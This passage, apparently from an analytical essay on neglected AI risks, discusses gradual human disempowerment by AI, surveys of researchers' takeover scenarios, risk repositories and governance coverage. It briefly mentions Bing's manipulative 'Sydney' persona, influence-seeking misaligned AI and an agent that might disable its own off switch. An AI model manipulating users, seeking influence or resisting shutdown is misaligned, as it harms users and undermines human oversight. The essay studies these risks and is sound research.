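The second step matters most. Every society so far has depended on human work, so it is easy to credit elections and laws with protection that people get partly because their work is needed.

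In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI takes over the work, companies will have less reason to care what people want. AI systems are cheap to copy and can work around the clock, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions for them. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do translation, fewer of them learn to translate, and employers who need translation then have to use AI.

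The early signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall would lose years in which workers still had leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom had distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. In the relative case, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities.

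One objection is that people who own capital could live on dividends instead of wages and tell their companies what to do. Beren Millidge answered in 2025 with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison isn't exact, since a modern investor can buy shares in a whole stock market, including its newest companies, far more easily than an eighteenth-century landowner could. But many people own few shares or none, and those who do own them depend on the state's courts and police to enforce their claims.

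The argument about culture has less evidence behind it. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without human believers. The paper's main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Even a model from another company could then reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and it shows only that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

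States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Political scientists contrast such countries with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make more states like this. Unlike a coup, this can happen without anyone wanting to seize power, if each government chooses AI over people because it is cheaper.

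### A state that no longer needs its workers

A hypothetical country, with invented figures, shows how the incentives could change. At first its government collects 100 billion a year, with 60 per cent coming from taxes on wages and 4 per cent from companies that run AI systems. Thirty years later it collects 300 billion a year, with 5 per cent coming from taxes on wages and 80 per cent from AI companies.

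| Event | Effect when wages supply 60 per cent | Effect when wages supply 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The state spends 2 billion on training, which raises wage-tax revenue by 5 per cent | Gain of 1 billion | Loss of 1.25 billion |
| A tenth of the workers emigrate | Loss of 6 per cent of revenue | Loss of 0.5 per cent |
| All workers strike for a month | Loss of 5 per cent of revenue | Loss of about 0.4 per cent |
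| AI companies move a quarter of their taxable business abroad | Loss of 1 per cent of revenue | Loss of 20 per cent |

The first three rows count only taxes on wages. In the early period, a general strike would also close factories, ports and tax offices. A finance minister who looked only at revenue would pay for the training and negotiate with the strikers in that period. Thirty years later, the same minister would cancel the training, wait for the strike to end and respond promptly to the AI companies.

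But ministers also want to be re-elected, and every vote counts the same however much tax the voter pays. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them. The state also has three times the revenue, so voters could demand generous incomes and good schools, and it could afford both. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Political scientists disagree about how much oil damages democracy elsewhere. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tend to be less democratic. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship.

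Elections could therefore protect a lot, as long as a government that loses one has to leave. Today a government that refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials, as Davidson and his co-authors noted in their work on coups, and it also needs taxpayers. In the later period taxpayers can withhold only 5 per cent of its money, and if AI systems run the offices and the police, the government doesn't need anyone else's cooperation either. People could still vote, but they would have lost most of their means of enforcing the result. This suggests that keeping people in the electoral commission, the courts and the chain of command matters more than keeping them in every job.

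### Would good advice prevent it?

The natural remedy for lost wages is to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden to the state. People would depend on the government for their living just as it came to depend less on them. Regulating AI-made culture carries a similar risk, because a state that decides what may circulate also influences what voters know. More direct democracy would give voters more power over the state, but would also expose it to whatever had shaped their opinions. These remedies could still be useful, but a country would have to protect its elections before, or at least while, it replaced wages with payments.

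*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. One is that if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI will help them deal with this one. For example, an honest AI adviser would tell both a finance minister and the voters where a policy leads. Christiano and Shulman had made a similar argument about Critch's production web.

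Good advice helps most when people do harm through ignorance, and less when anyone who acts alone to prevent the harm loses by it. In one of 80,000 Hours' examples, a company's board goes against the advice of its AI systems and its share price plummets, because the AI had the better business strategy. Even if an adviser warned every board of the long-term danger, each would still have to wait for its rivals to act. AI could also help rivals draft agreements and check that they comply, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. I think the objection succeeds if such help arrives while workers and voters still have bargaining power. If it arrives later, they may be powerless to act on even excellent advice.

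Another objection is that this is ordinary misalignment under a different name, since AI systems that help impoverish people obviously don't do what people want. That depends on whose wishes count. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole would presumably refuse to take part, but developers usually aim only for a system that does what they or its users intend. Every system in the hypothetical country could meet that standard. The tax software assesses taxes correctly, the companies' systems make money for their owners, and the minister's adviser balances the budget. Kulveit and colleagues add to the confusion by using "alignment" for both single AI systems and whole societies, but they are right that aligning each system doesn't guarantee an aligned society.

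### The missing opposition

In August 2026, Jedlička objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He examined the work of Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. He argued that in both, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people look on while technology determines the outcome.

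Jedlička listed social mechanisms that could change the course of events, including organized resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may organize better than those earlier workers did. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička imagined a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and radicals who have lost work or autonomy to it.

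People might not lose influence everywhere, because institutions differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Personal experience with AI could also divide people. Someone who grows up with an AI companion may defend AI, while someone who feels watched and directed by it may rebel.

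His main proposal was to distinguish the technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", in which people who expect that threshold cause an upheaval that redirects AI development before anyone reaches it. Warnings about AI could then be self-defeating, because they could lead people to prevent the predicted outcome.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution, but mostly as forms of pressure that AI will weaken. They say little about the years before automated police exist, when protest could still work. They do address differences between countries, arguing that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens may lose power to countries that don't. The strength of this argument depends on how large the benefits are and whether the cautious countries act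 together.

The historical examples also count both for and against Jedlička's argument. The machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. He also accepts that a suppressed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He leaves the conditions under which resistance would win to future research. His mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely, but some of them still lead to disempowerment, with more conflict along the way.

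### From an argument to a research topic

Unlike Bostrom in 2004, Kulveit and colleagues gave researchers things to measure. They proposed tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, the complexity of legislation, and AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also wrote that nobody had "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and called for help from economics, political science, sociology and anthropology.

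In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented an eleven-page version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It was a position paper, a type that argues for a view instead of reporting new results. Its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, was blunter than the earlier version's. Acceptance at ICML brought the subject to the engineers who build AI, although much of the work the paper calls for belongs to other disciplines.

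80,000 Hours gave gradual disempowerment its own profile but marked it "exploratory". The organization is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and which interventions would help, so it mainly recommends research to clarify the issue. It names four places where people might do this research: the Alignment of Complex Systems group (which led the 2025 paper), Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the profile and the foundation's interest are not independent signs of support.

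*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil and argues that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their reason to invest in people.

Some empirical work has begun at a smaller scale. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2025 paper, reported on about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found a severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. With millions of conversations a day, that rate involves many people. But the study measured effects on individual users, and a country could lose control of its institutions even if all its citizens still thought clearly.

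### Seen from either pole

The older debates may explain the delay, because people on either side of each one had a reason to study other risks.

| Axis | Why one pole hid it | Why the other pole hid it |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff** | Fast: AI takes over before institutions can decay | Slow: people have time to correct mistakes |
| **Number of powers** | One: the question is whether the dominant AI is aligned | Many: the danger is a race or a war |
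| **Kind of system** | Tool: people still make the decisions | Agent: the danger is an AI that seeks power |
| **Cause of harm** | Accident: every system works as intended | Misuse: nobody means any harm |
| **Time** | Present: the early stages bring benefits | Future: no single event counts as the catastrophe |

The first two rows fit the record poorly. Anyone who expected a slow takeoff and many powers could foresee gradual disempowerment, and several people did. Bostrom described it in 2004, and participants in the 2015 workshop asked what would become of democracy and of humans who own capital. Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Critch's production web followed. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 Critch saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

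The rows on the kind of system and the cause of harm offer a better explanation. Kulveit and colleagues observed in 2025 that discussion still centred on deliberate misuse and on misaligned systems that act abruptly, and that these scenarios had motivated most of the work. Yet AI's effect on nuclear deterrence, which is neither accident nor misuse, received more study than most structural risks. Deterrence already had its own discipline and decades of theory. Research relevant to the loss of human influence was split among labour economists, political scientists who studied oil states and scholars of cultural evolution, who had little reason to read one another's work.

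The table also relies on hindsight. Its ten cells are ten chances to find a reason why people missed a risk, and a patient reader could probably fill them in for other neglected risks too.

Research on gradual disempowerment grew within months of the term appearing, as one would expect if the lack of a name had held it back. But by then companies were selling AI agents that did parts of people's jobs, which made the scenario easier to believe and to study. For ten years before that, the field had a memorable word for the underlying trap, Moloch, and an essay about it that members urged each other to read. The word spread widely without producing a comparable research programme, at a time when no AI could do an official's work.

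## What counts of papers, policies and opinions show

Each of these debates left some risk with little study, but the evidence for this came mostly from the opinions of people in the field. Several groups have since surveyed researchers about which dangers they expected, or counted the risks that authors mentioned, people worked on, evaluations measured or governments addressed in law. A risk can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, so a single low figure does not show that everyone neglected it.

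### Five scenarios in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, who later wrote about structural risk with Whittlestone, ran a survey with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They sent it to 135 researchers, most of them at organizations concerned with advanced AI, such as FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was to blame:

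- "Superintelligence": a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like".
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, as in the first part of Christiano's post.
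- War: developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

The median answer for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. "Other scenarios" got 20 per cent, more than any named one.

These probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe happening. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and gives war 12.5 per cent of that, thinks there is a 1.25 per cent chance of catastrophe through war. For a researcher who starts from 40 per cent and gives the same answer, the chance is 5 per cent. The survey therefore shows how people weighed the scenarios against one another, but not how worried they were.

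The six medians add up to between 70 and 82.5 per cent instead of 100, because a median is the middle answer and doesn't depend on how extreme the others are. If three people answer 5, 10 and 75 per cent, the median is 10 and the mean is 30. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70 per cent or more. Similar medians therefore don't show that researchers agreed the scenarios were equally likely. Most respondents thought some scenarios were much likelier than others, and 64 per cent gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

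The median respondent put half the probability on the first three scenarios combined, in which misaligned AI takes control. That leaves about half for war, misuse and everything else, which alignment research does not address directly.

In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Because the estimate was a share of the total risk, they may not have come to think the scenario less likely in absolute terms. Suppose someone once saw a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, all of it from a single hostile AI, and later added a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe through war. The hostile AI's share would fall from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, although its probability would still be 5 per cent.

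Clarke, Carlier and Schuett pointed out that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, even though the estimates were similar. Nearly all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and most of the scenarios respondents described under "other" had no public write-up at all. This comes close to the fourth sign, a known and plausible risk that gets little work. But the survey measured only plausibility, and the claim about scrutiny was the surveyors' own judgement, though few people who knew the literature would have disputed it.

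The survey has other limits. The sixty people who did not reply may have held different views. The sample came largely from the close-knit community whose blind spots are in question. A question about existential catastrophe leaves out every lesser harm. The answers predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

### What authors list

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader count. It covers the risks listed in "frameworks", the team's term for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024, then asked experts what was missing. They copied out each risk as the framework presented it, and one coder assigned it to the most fitting category.

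The team started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and revised it whenever a risk did not fit. They added races between developers and failures of governance, which the 2022 version did not cover. The revised taxonomy has seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "malicious actors and misuse", divided into 24 subdomains.

The latest version of the AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The average framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and none covers all of them. A company that uses only one framework will probably miss most of the kinds of risk named in the others.

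About 77 per cent of the frameworks mention at least one socioeconomic or environmental harm, almost the same as the 78 per cent that mention a failure or limitation of AI systems themselves. This is evidence against the claim that researchers ignored social risks. It is more plausible that the AI safety field neglected them while scholars of ethics, law and public administration did not.

The 77 per cent reflects a lenient test, however, because a framework counts if it mentions any of the domain's six subdomains. One framework, on harm to animals, qualifies only because it mentions environmental harm. The figures for single subdomains are lower: 44 per cent of frameworks mention inequality or worse jobs, 41 per cent the centralization of power, and 21 per cent competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

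Competitive dynamics also accounts for only about 1 per cent of the individual risks, so the frameworks that include it tend to list it only once. In the repository's first version, only 12 per cent of frameworks mentioned it. Slattery, who leads the project, called this surprising in an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024).

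Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in only five of the frameworks, or 7 per cent. One of the five is the 2025 report by Hammond and his co-authors, which covers only these risks. In *New Report*, its announcement of that document, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that most research and policy discussion was about single agents or less advanced AI. The foundation exists to promote the subject, but the count supports its claim.

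Some of the shortage may come from how the risks were coded. The repository had 23 subdomains in August 2024, and multi-agent risks had become the 24th by the April 2025 version. None of the 43 frameworks in the first version counts towards it. One of these is a taxonomy that Critch wrote with Stuart Russell in 2023, which the coders placed under competitive dynamics and governance failure, among other headings. Critch's production web involves many automated companies interacting, so another coder might well have called some of the risks he describes multi-agent. Because each risk goes into only one subdomain, a topic that spans several can look smaller than it is.

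Gradual disempowerment has no subdomain of its own. The nearest is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which appears in 34 per cent of frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines this by its effects on individuals, who may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or let their minds weaken. The danger that a government will no longer need its taxpayers is different, and could be classified under agency, inequality, power or governance depending on how an author words it.

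### A trace of the accident–misuse axis

The repository also sorts risks by cause. Coders recorded whether an author attributed a risk to humans or to AI, and whether the harm was intended. The largest combination, at 18 per cent of all risks, is intended harm that humans cause with deployed AI, which roughly matches misuse. The second largest, at 14 per cent, is unintended harm that deployed AI causes, which roughly matches accident.

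Many risks fit neither category. Coders marked the cause as "other" in 20 per cent of cases and the intent as "other" in 30 per cent. For loss of human agency the figures are 50 and 48 per cent, and no other subdomain has as many risks without a clear cause. For fraud and scams they are 13 and 17 per cent. This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument that the opposition between accident and misuse suits some dangers much better than others. It also shows that dozens of authors still wrote about dangers that fit neither category. Slattery and colleagues themselves warn that choosing between human and AI causes simplifies risks that come from the interaction of the two.

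### What governments write down

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) applied the same categories to laws, standards and policy proposals. They worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which maintains an archive of such documents. The pilot covered more than 950 documents, and the April 2026 update covers over 1,000, according to CSET's notice. A language model rates how well each document covers each subdomain.

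The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the five subdomains covered by the most documents and the five covered by the fewest. The table compares these rankings with the repository's figures for ten subdomains.

| Subdomain | Frameworks that mention it | Share of all listed risks | Coverage in governance documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% | In between |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% | Among the five highest |
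| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% | In between |
| Centralization of power | 41% | 4% | Among the five lowest |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% | In between |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 34% | 7% | Among the five highest |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% | Among the five lowest |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 3% | Among the five highest |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% | In between |
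| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% | Among the five lowest |

More frameworks mention the centralization of power than mention security flaws or a lack of transparency, but far fewer governance documents cover it than cover those two risks. Authors who list risks had therefore noticed it, so the gap arose between listing risks and writing rules about them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that officials may find it easier to deal with risks that already have technical or legal frameworks. Legislators can protect privacy by extending a privacy law, but there is no comparable statute on the devaluation of human effort.

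The ranking depends heavily on the archive. Most of its documents are English-language texts from the United States, the majority of them federal, and many are proposals that never became law. The archive includes only documents that deal directly with AI, but competition law can restrain a dominant AI company, and labour law can protect its employees, without mentioning AI. The count therefore probably understates how far governments regulate economic risks.

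Another weakness is that a language model did the rating. According to CSET's account of the pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The model also tends to report coverage where there is none if a text contains a lot of language about governance. This makes the high score for "governance failure", one of the five most covered subdomains, particularly doubtful. The low scores are somewhat safer, since this kind of error would raise them. A systematic validation study is still under way, according to the MIT AI Governance Map.

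### Agendas, staff and evaluations

The framing axes had most of their influence in the AI safety field, but the risk frameworks and the governance documents both come partly from outside it. The fullest inventory of the field's technical work is *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which lists about 800 papers and posts by research agenda. Its compilers searched for papers on "alignment", went through a year of posts on the Alignment Forum and spent about two hours on each agenda.

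*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches research agendas to a list of core problems that one alignment researcher drew up in 2023. It assigns 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only 6 to corrigibility. Attention is thus uneven even among the classic problems of misaligned agents. Counting agendas is a poor way to measure effort, though, since two people may work on one agenda and a large team at Google DeepMind on another.

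The review added a section on approaches that start from many agents, which suggests that the topic had grown enough to need one. It covers little economics or politics because its subject is technical research, so it is not evidence that nobody studies how states lose their dependence on workers.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* used a language model for part of the sorting, which caused errors. In a comment on the review, a member of one of the listed teams reported that the titles of the team's three outputs were invented, although the links were correct, and that a critique of the team's work did not exist. The counts are accurate enough to separate 24 from 6, but not to rank agendas that differ by one or two.

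Estimates of staff give a better idea of effort. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field for several years, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 100 on other AI safety work, such as governance. For 2025 his estimates were about 600 and 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from a quarter to almost half in three years, a large change for a field that critics describe as narrowly technical. These figures don't show which risks the new people study, since a governance researcher may work entirely on biological weapons.

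Funding is even harder to sort by risk. Foundations usually publish their grants by recipient, and an institute can spend one grant on several topics. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants are unusually easy to sort because each came with a summary, but they cover only one round. The 2025 review does not collect funding figures. Claims about the share of funding that a kind of risk receives therefore rest on guesses about how recipients spend the money.

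Evaluations determine which dangers developers can detect. In the 2025 review, the category for capabilities and tendencies in general contains 34 papers. There are 13 on how well models act autonomously over long tasks, 11 on whether models understand their own situation, and 6 on biological and chemical weapons. All of these measure something about a model rather than what happens to the organization that adopts it.

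Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found a similar imbalance in 2023. They distinguished evaluations of what a system can do, how people use it, and how it affects society. Most existing evaluations were of the first kind, which is easier to carry out, as the hypothetical benefits ministry illustrates. A team can check in an afternoon whether the system recommends the right decision on 500 old claims. They would need an experiment with real officials to learn how often those officials notice a wrong recommendation. To find out whether the ministry can still do without the system, researchers would have to follow several ministries for ten years and compare them with others that never bought it.

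The small number of evaluations of social effects is therefore weak evidence that researchers consider such effects unimportant. The shortage still matters, because a company that decides whether to release a model based on its evaluations won't delay the release over a harm that none of them measures.

### Which changes over time are real

Many of these counts exist in more than one version, and comparing versions can suggest trends. The share of risk frameworks that mention competitive dynamics rose from 12 per cent in August 2024 (about 5 of 43) to 21 per cent in the latest version (about 15 of 74), so roughly 10 of the 31 frameworks added since then mention them.

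The apparent sharp rise in interest may only reflect which documents people chose to recommend. The first 43 frameworks came mostly from a systematic search, while the additions came from recommendations. Some of the additions are also older than most of the original documents, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of human-level AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine frameworks added that December, including one from 2023.

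The annual review of technical safety had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its compilers say that the field grew and that they also looked harder, and nobody can separate the two effects. A change in a governance rating may come from a change of scale, because the researchers replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one between the pilot and the update, according to a 2026 summary by the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven.

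McAleese's two estimates are easier to compare because the same person counted the same kinds of staff both times. The 69 per cent in the 2020 survey also describes how the same people changed, though it relies on their memory of their earlier beliefs. Comparisons within one version of a count are generally more reliable than comparisons between versions. Within a version, the same team applied the same rules to power and to privacy, even if the rules were imperfect.

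None of the counts goes back far enough to show how the older debates affected which risks were studied. About 93 per cent of the repository's frameworks appeared after 2020, and only five date from the years when most of the oppositions formed. Three of the five mention inequality or worse jobs. None mentions competitive dynamics, although Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled an AI race in 2013. Their paper did not classify risks, so the repository's rules would have excluded it.

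## What the cases share and what else could explain them

These counts start too late to show whether the axes steered research, so the debates remain the best evidence. The table compares the five cases on the four signs of steering.

| Axis | Came before the work? | Given as a reason? | Work at the poles? | Known risk with little work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast or slow takeoff** | Partly: Yudkowsky already wanted a theory of Friendliness in 2008 | Sometimes, alongside tractability and recruitment | For a time, when theory and experiments competed | Institutions that slowly lose the ability to correct course |
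| **One power or many** | Yes: Bostrom defined "singleton" in 2005 | Yes, often to call for neglected work | No: most work was about one system and its user | Life after the race, and power grabs with obedient AI |
| **Tool or agent** | No: arguments about agents came first | Yes: Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio all did so | At one pole, agents | Dependence on tools that work well |
| **Accident or misuse** | Mostly not: the research agendas helped create the distinction | Sometimes: the 2018 report covered only deliberate harm | Yes | Structural risks |
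| **Present or future** | No: the labels described existing groups | Sometimes, though people often meant size or certainty | Probably | Effects over the next ten or twenty years |

No row shows all four signs clearly. The distinction between tools and agents has the strongest evidence from stated reasons but some of the weakest from timing. The timing fits for the distinction between one power and many, but research did not concentrate on either side. If framing were the main cause, the signs should appear together more often.

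Only the last column has a clear entry in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. These oppositions are well known partly because critics complained about what they left out. Most risks get little study anyway, so almost any opposition would leave out some neglected risk. The five cases are also not independent, because Bostrom, Christiano and Dafoe each took part in several.

### How an axis could steer work

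Opponents can argue over one question for years while both take the answer to another for granted. In the takeoff debate, both sides mostly assumed that misaligned AI was the main danger. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought described a broader assumption, common among people who expect superintelligence, which they called the "all or nothing" view. On this view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve all their other problems. Someone who believes this may change their mind about the speed of takeoff, and so about how to work on alignment, without finding a reason to work on anything else.

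It is hard to tell how many people held this view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than they had expected. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that research on AI governance was never only about misalignment.

Researchers may also already have a method for studying one side of an axis but not the other, as happened with agents and tools. Anyone who models an advanced AI as an agent can use decision theory to specify its values and options and calculate which option it will choose. Researchers used this approach to show why an agent might disable its own off switch. Nobody had a comparable way to calculate what happens to an office that relies on an AI tool.

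Research later shifted from philosophy and theory to experiments on real models, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on one person's table of 323 events. The table has few events in agent foundations after 2021. Many of the new experiments were still about systems with goals of their own. This suggests that convenience was not researchers' only reason for studying agents, though by then language models had made experiments on agents easy too.

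Classifying a risk as an accident or as misuse can help people find someone to act on it. They can turn to engineers for an accident, and to the police or access restrictions for misuse. Nobody has the job of fixing a structural risk, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains why even a cautious official might not take it on. Under the precautionary principle, an official should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. But when danger builds up over many decisions, each one may add too little to reach that threshold.

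Suppose a regulator blocks any AI system with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two hundred systems that each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance would all pass, yet the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe would be about 18 per cent. The regulator could judge all 200 together and block them, but the principle does not specify how many decisions to consider at once.

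Labels can also reach newcomers through reading lists, career advice and calls for proposals. This may have helped keep research on present harms separate from research on future catastrophe. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues say many real careers look much like this. They also note that people often describe the AI safety community as the opponent of the "AI ethics" community, which works on present harms. A student who enters through one community may therefore encounter the other's work mainly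 as the work of a rival.

This route into the field has grown large. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training, some of it by 80,000 Hours. The Coefficient Giving team that funds such efforts gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by one of its members.

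None of this shows that a label changed anyone's choice of topic. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to describe one community and did not study parallel ones in depth, so they had no comparison group of students who started from a different reading list. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes the community's culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking, which is more than this evidence supports. A talk notice from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) mentions a companion study of how alignment researchers work, which is closer to the question of how they choose problems.

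A reading list can also draw attention to what an axis leaves out, as the introductory course that assigned Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay did.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Researchers may have worked on whatever they expected to do the most damage. If so, two risks they considered equally serious should have received similar attention, wherever they fell on an axis. The framing account predicts that the risk at a pole would get more. Expected severity fits the split between present harms and future catastrophe best, because funders said they preferred problems that could affect more people more deeply. It fits the 2020 survey badly, because the researchers surveyed gave similar weight to scenarios that had received very different amounts of scrutiny.

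Caring only about the largest risks doesn't have to limit research to alignment either. MacAskill and Moorhouse chose their topics by how much was at stake, and their list runs from new weapons to the ownership of asteroids.

Another possible explanation is that researchers chose problems they could run experiments on. If so, research should shift when new tools arrive, even if the vocabulary stays the same, and researchers should study the measurable part of a scenario first. The takeoff case fits this well, because researchers concentrated on the half of Christiano's "What failure looks like" that they could reproduce in a trained model. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives another example. Papers on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, multiplied far faster than one would expect from the field's small recorded grants. Those grant figures exclude what companies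 spend on their own research, so money may explain more of this growth than the figures indicate.

Researchers' training may have mattered more than severity or experiments. If so, people from other disciplines should study different risks even when they use the same labels. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants fit this prediction, since they went largely to computer scientists, most of whom proposed work on single systems.

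Dafoe came from the social sciences and took up other questions. Before working on AI, he studied great-power politics and technological determinism, the idea that technology drives history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said of how people come to adopt a technology that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new tool until one of them gains an advantage from it, and then the others have to adopt it or fall behind. His later essay with Zwetsloot applied much the same idea to AI.

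Dafoe's account of the history of technology supports both the training explanation and the framing account. He says that a generation of scholars used ethnography and sociology to study how people made particular decisions about technology. These methods were poor at explaining long trends across whole societies, so hardly anyone studied those trends. When Dafoe wanted to explain them as a doctoral student, his department told him that this was technological determinism, a label scholars used mainly for views they rejected. The label made it harder to study trends that scholars' methods had already led them to neglect.

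Another possible explanation is that AI companies mainly fund research on problems they can fix. If so, people who use the same vocabulary should do different work inside and outside companies. The distinction between accident and misuse fits this explanation, because Google DeepMind listed structural risks in its safety plan but left them out of its programme, while the detailed studies of AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment came from groups outside the large AI companies. However, companies also support some non-technical work. Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind advises on norms, regulation and institutions as well as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

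*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". The framing account lacks comparable testimony from a researcher about why people avoid certain projects. In this case, they feared that the company would not let them publish, and their reason had nothing to do with an axis used to frame the debate.

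The employee is a single anonymous source, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly attributed the recent surge in one kind of interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them.

Finally, AI safety researchers may have left some risks alone because economists, political scientists and others were already studying them. If so, research in other fields should fill the gap. It largely does for dependence on tools, which specialists in aviation and industrial control had studied since the 1980s.

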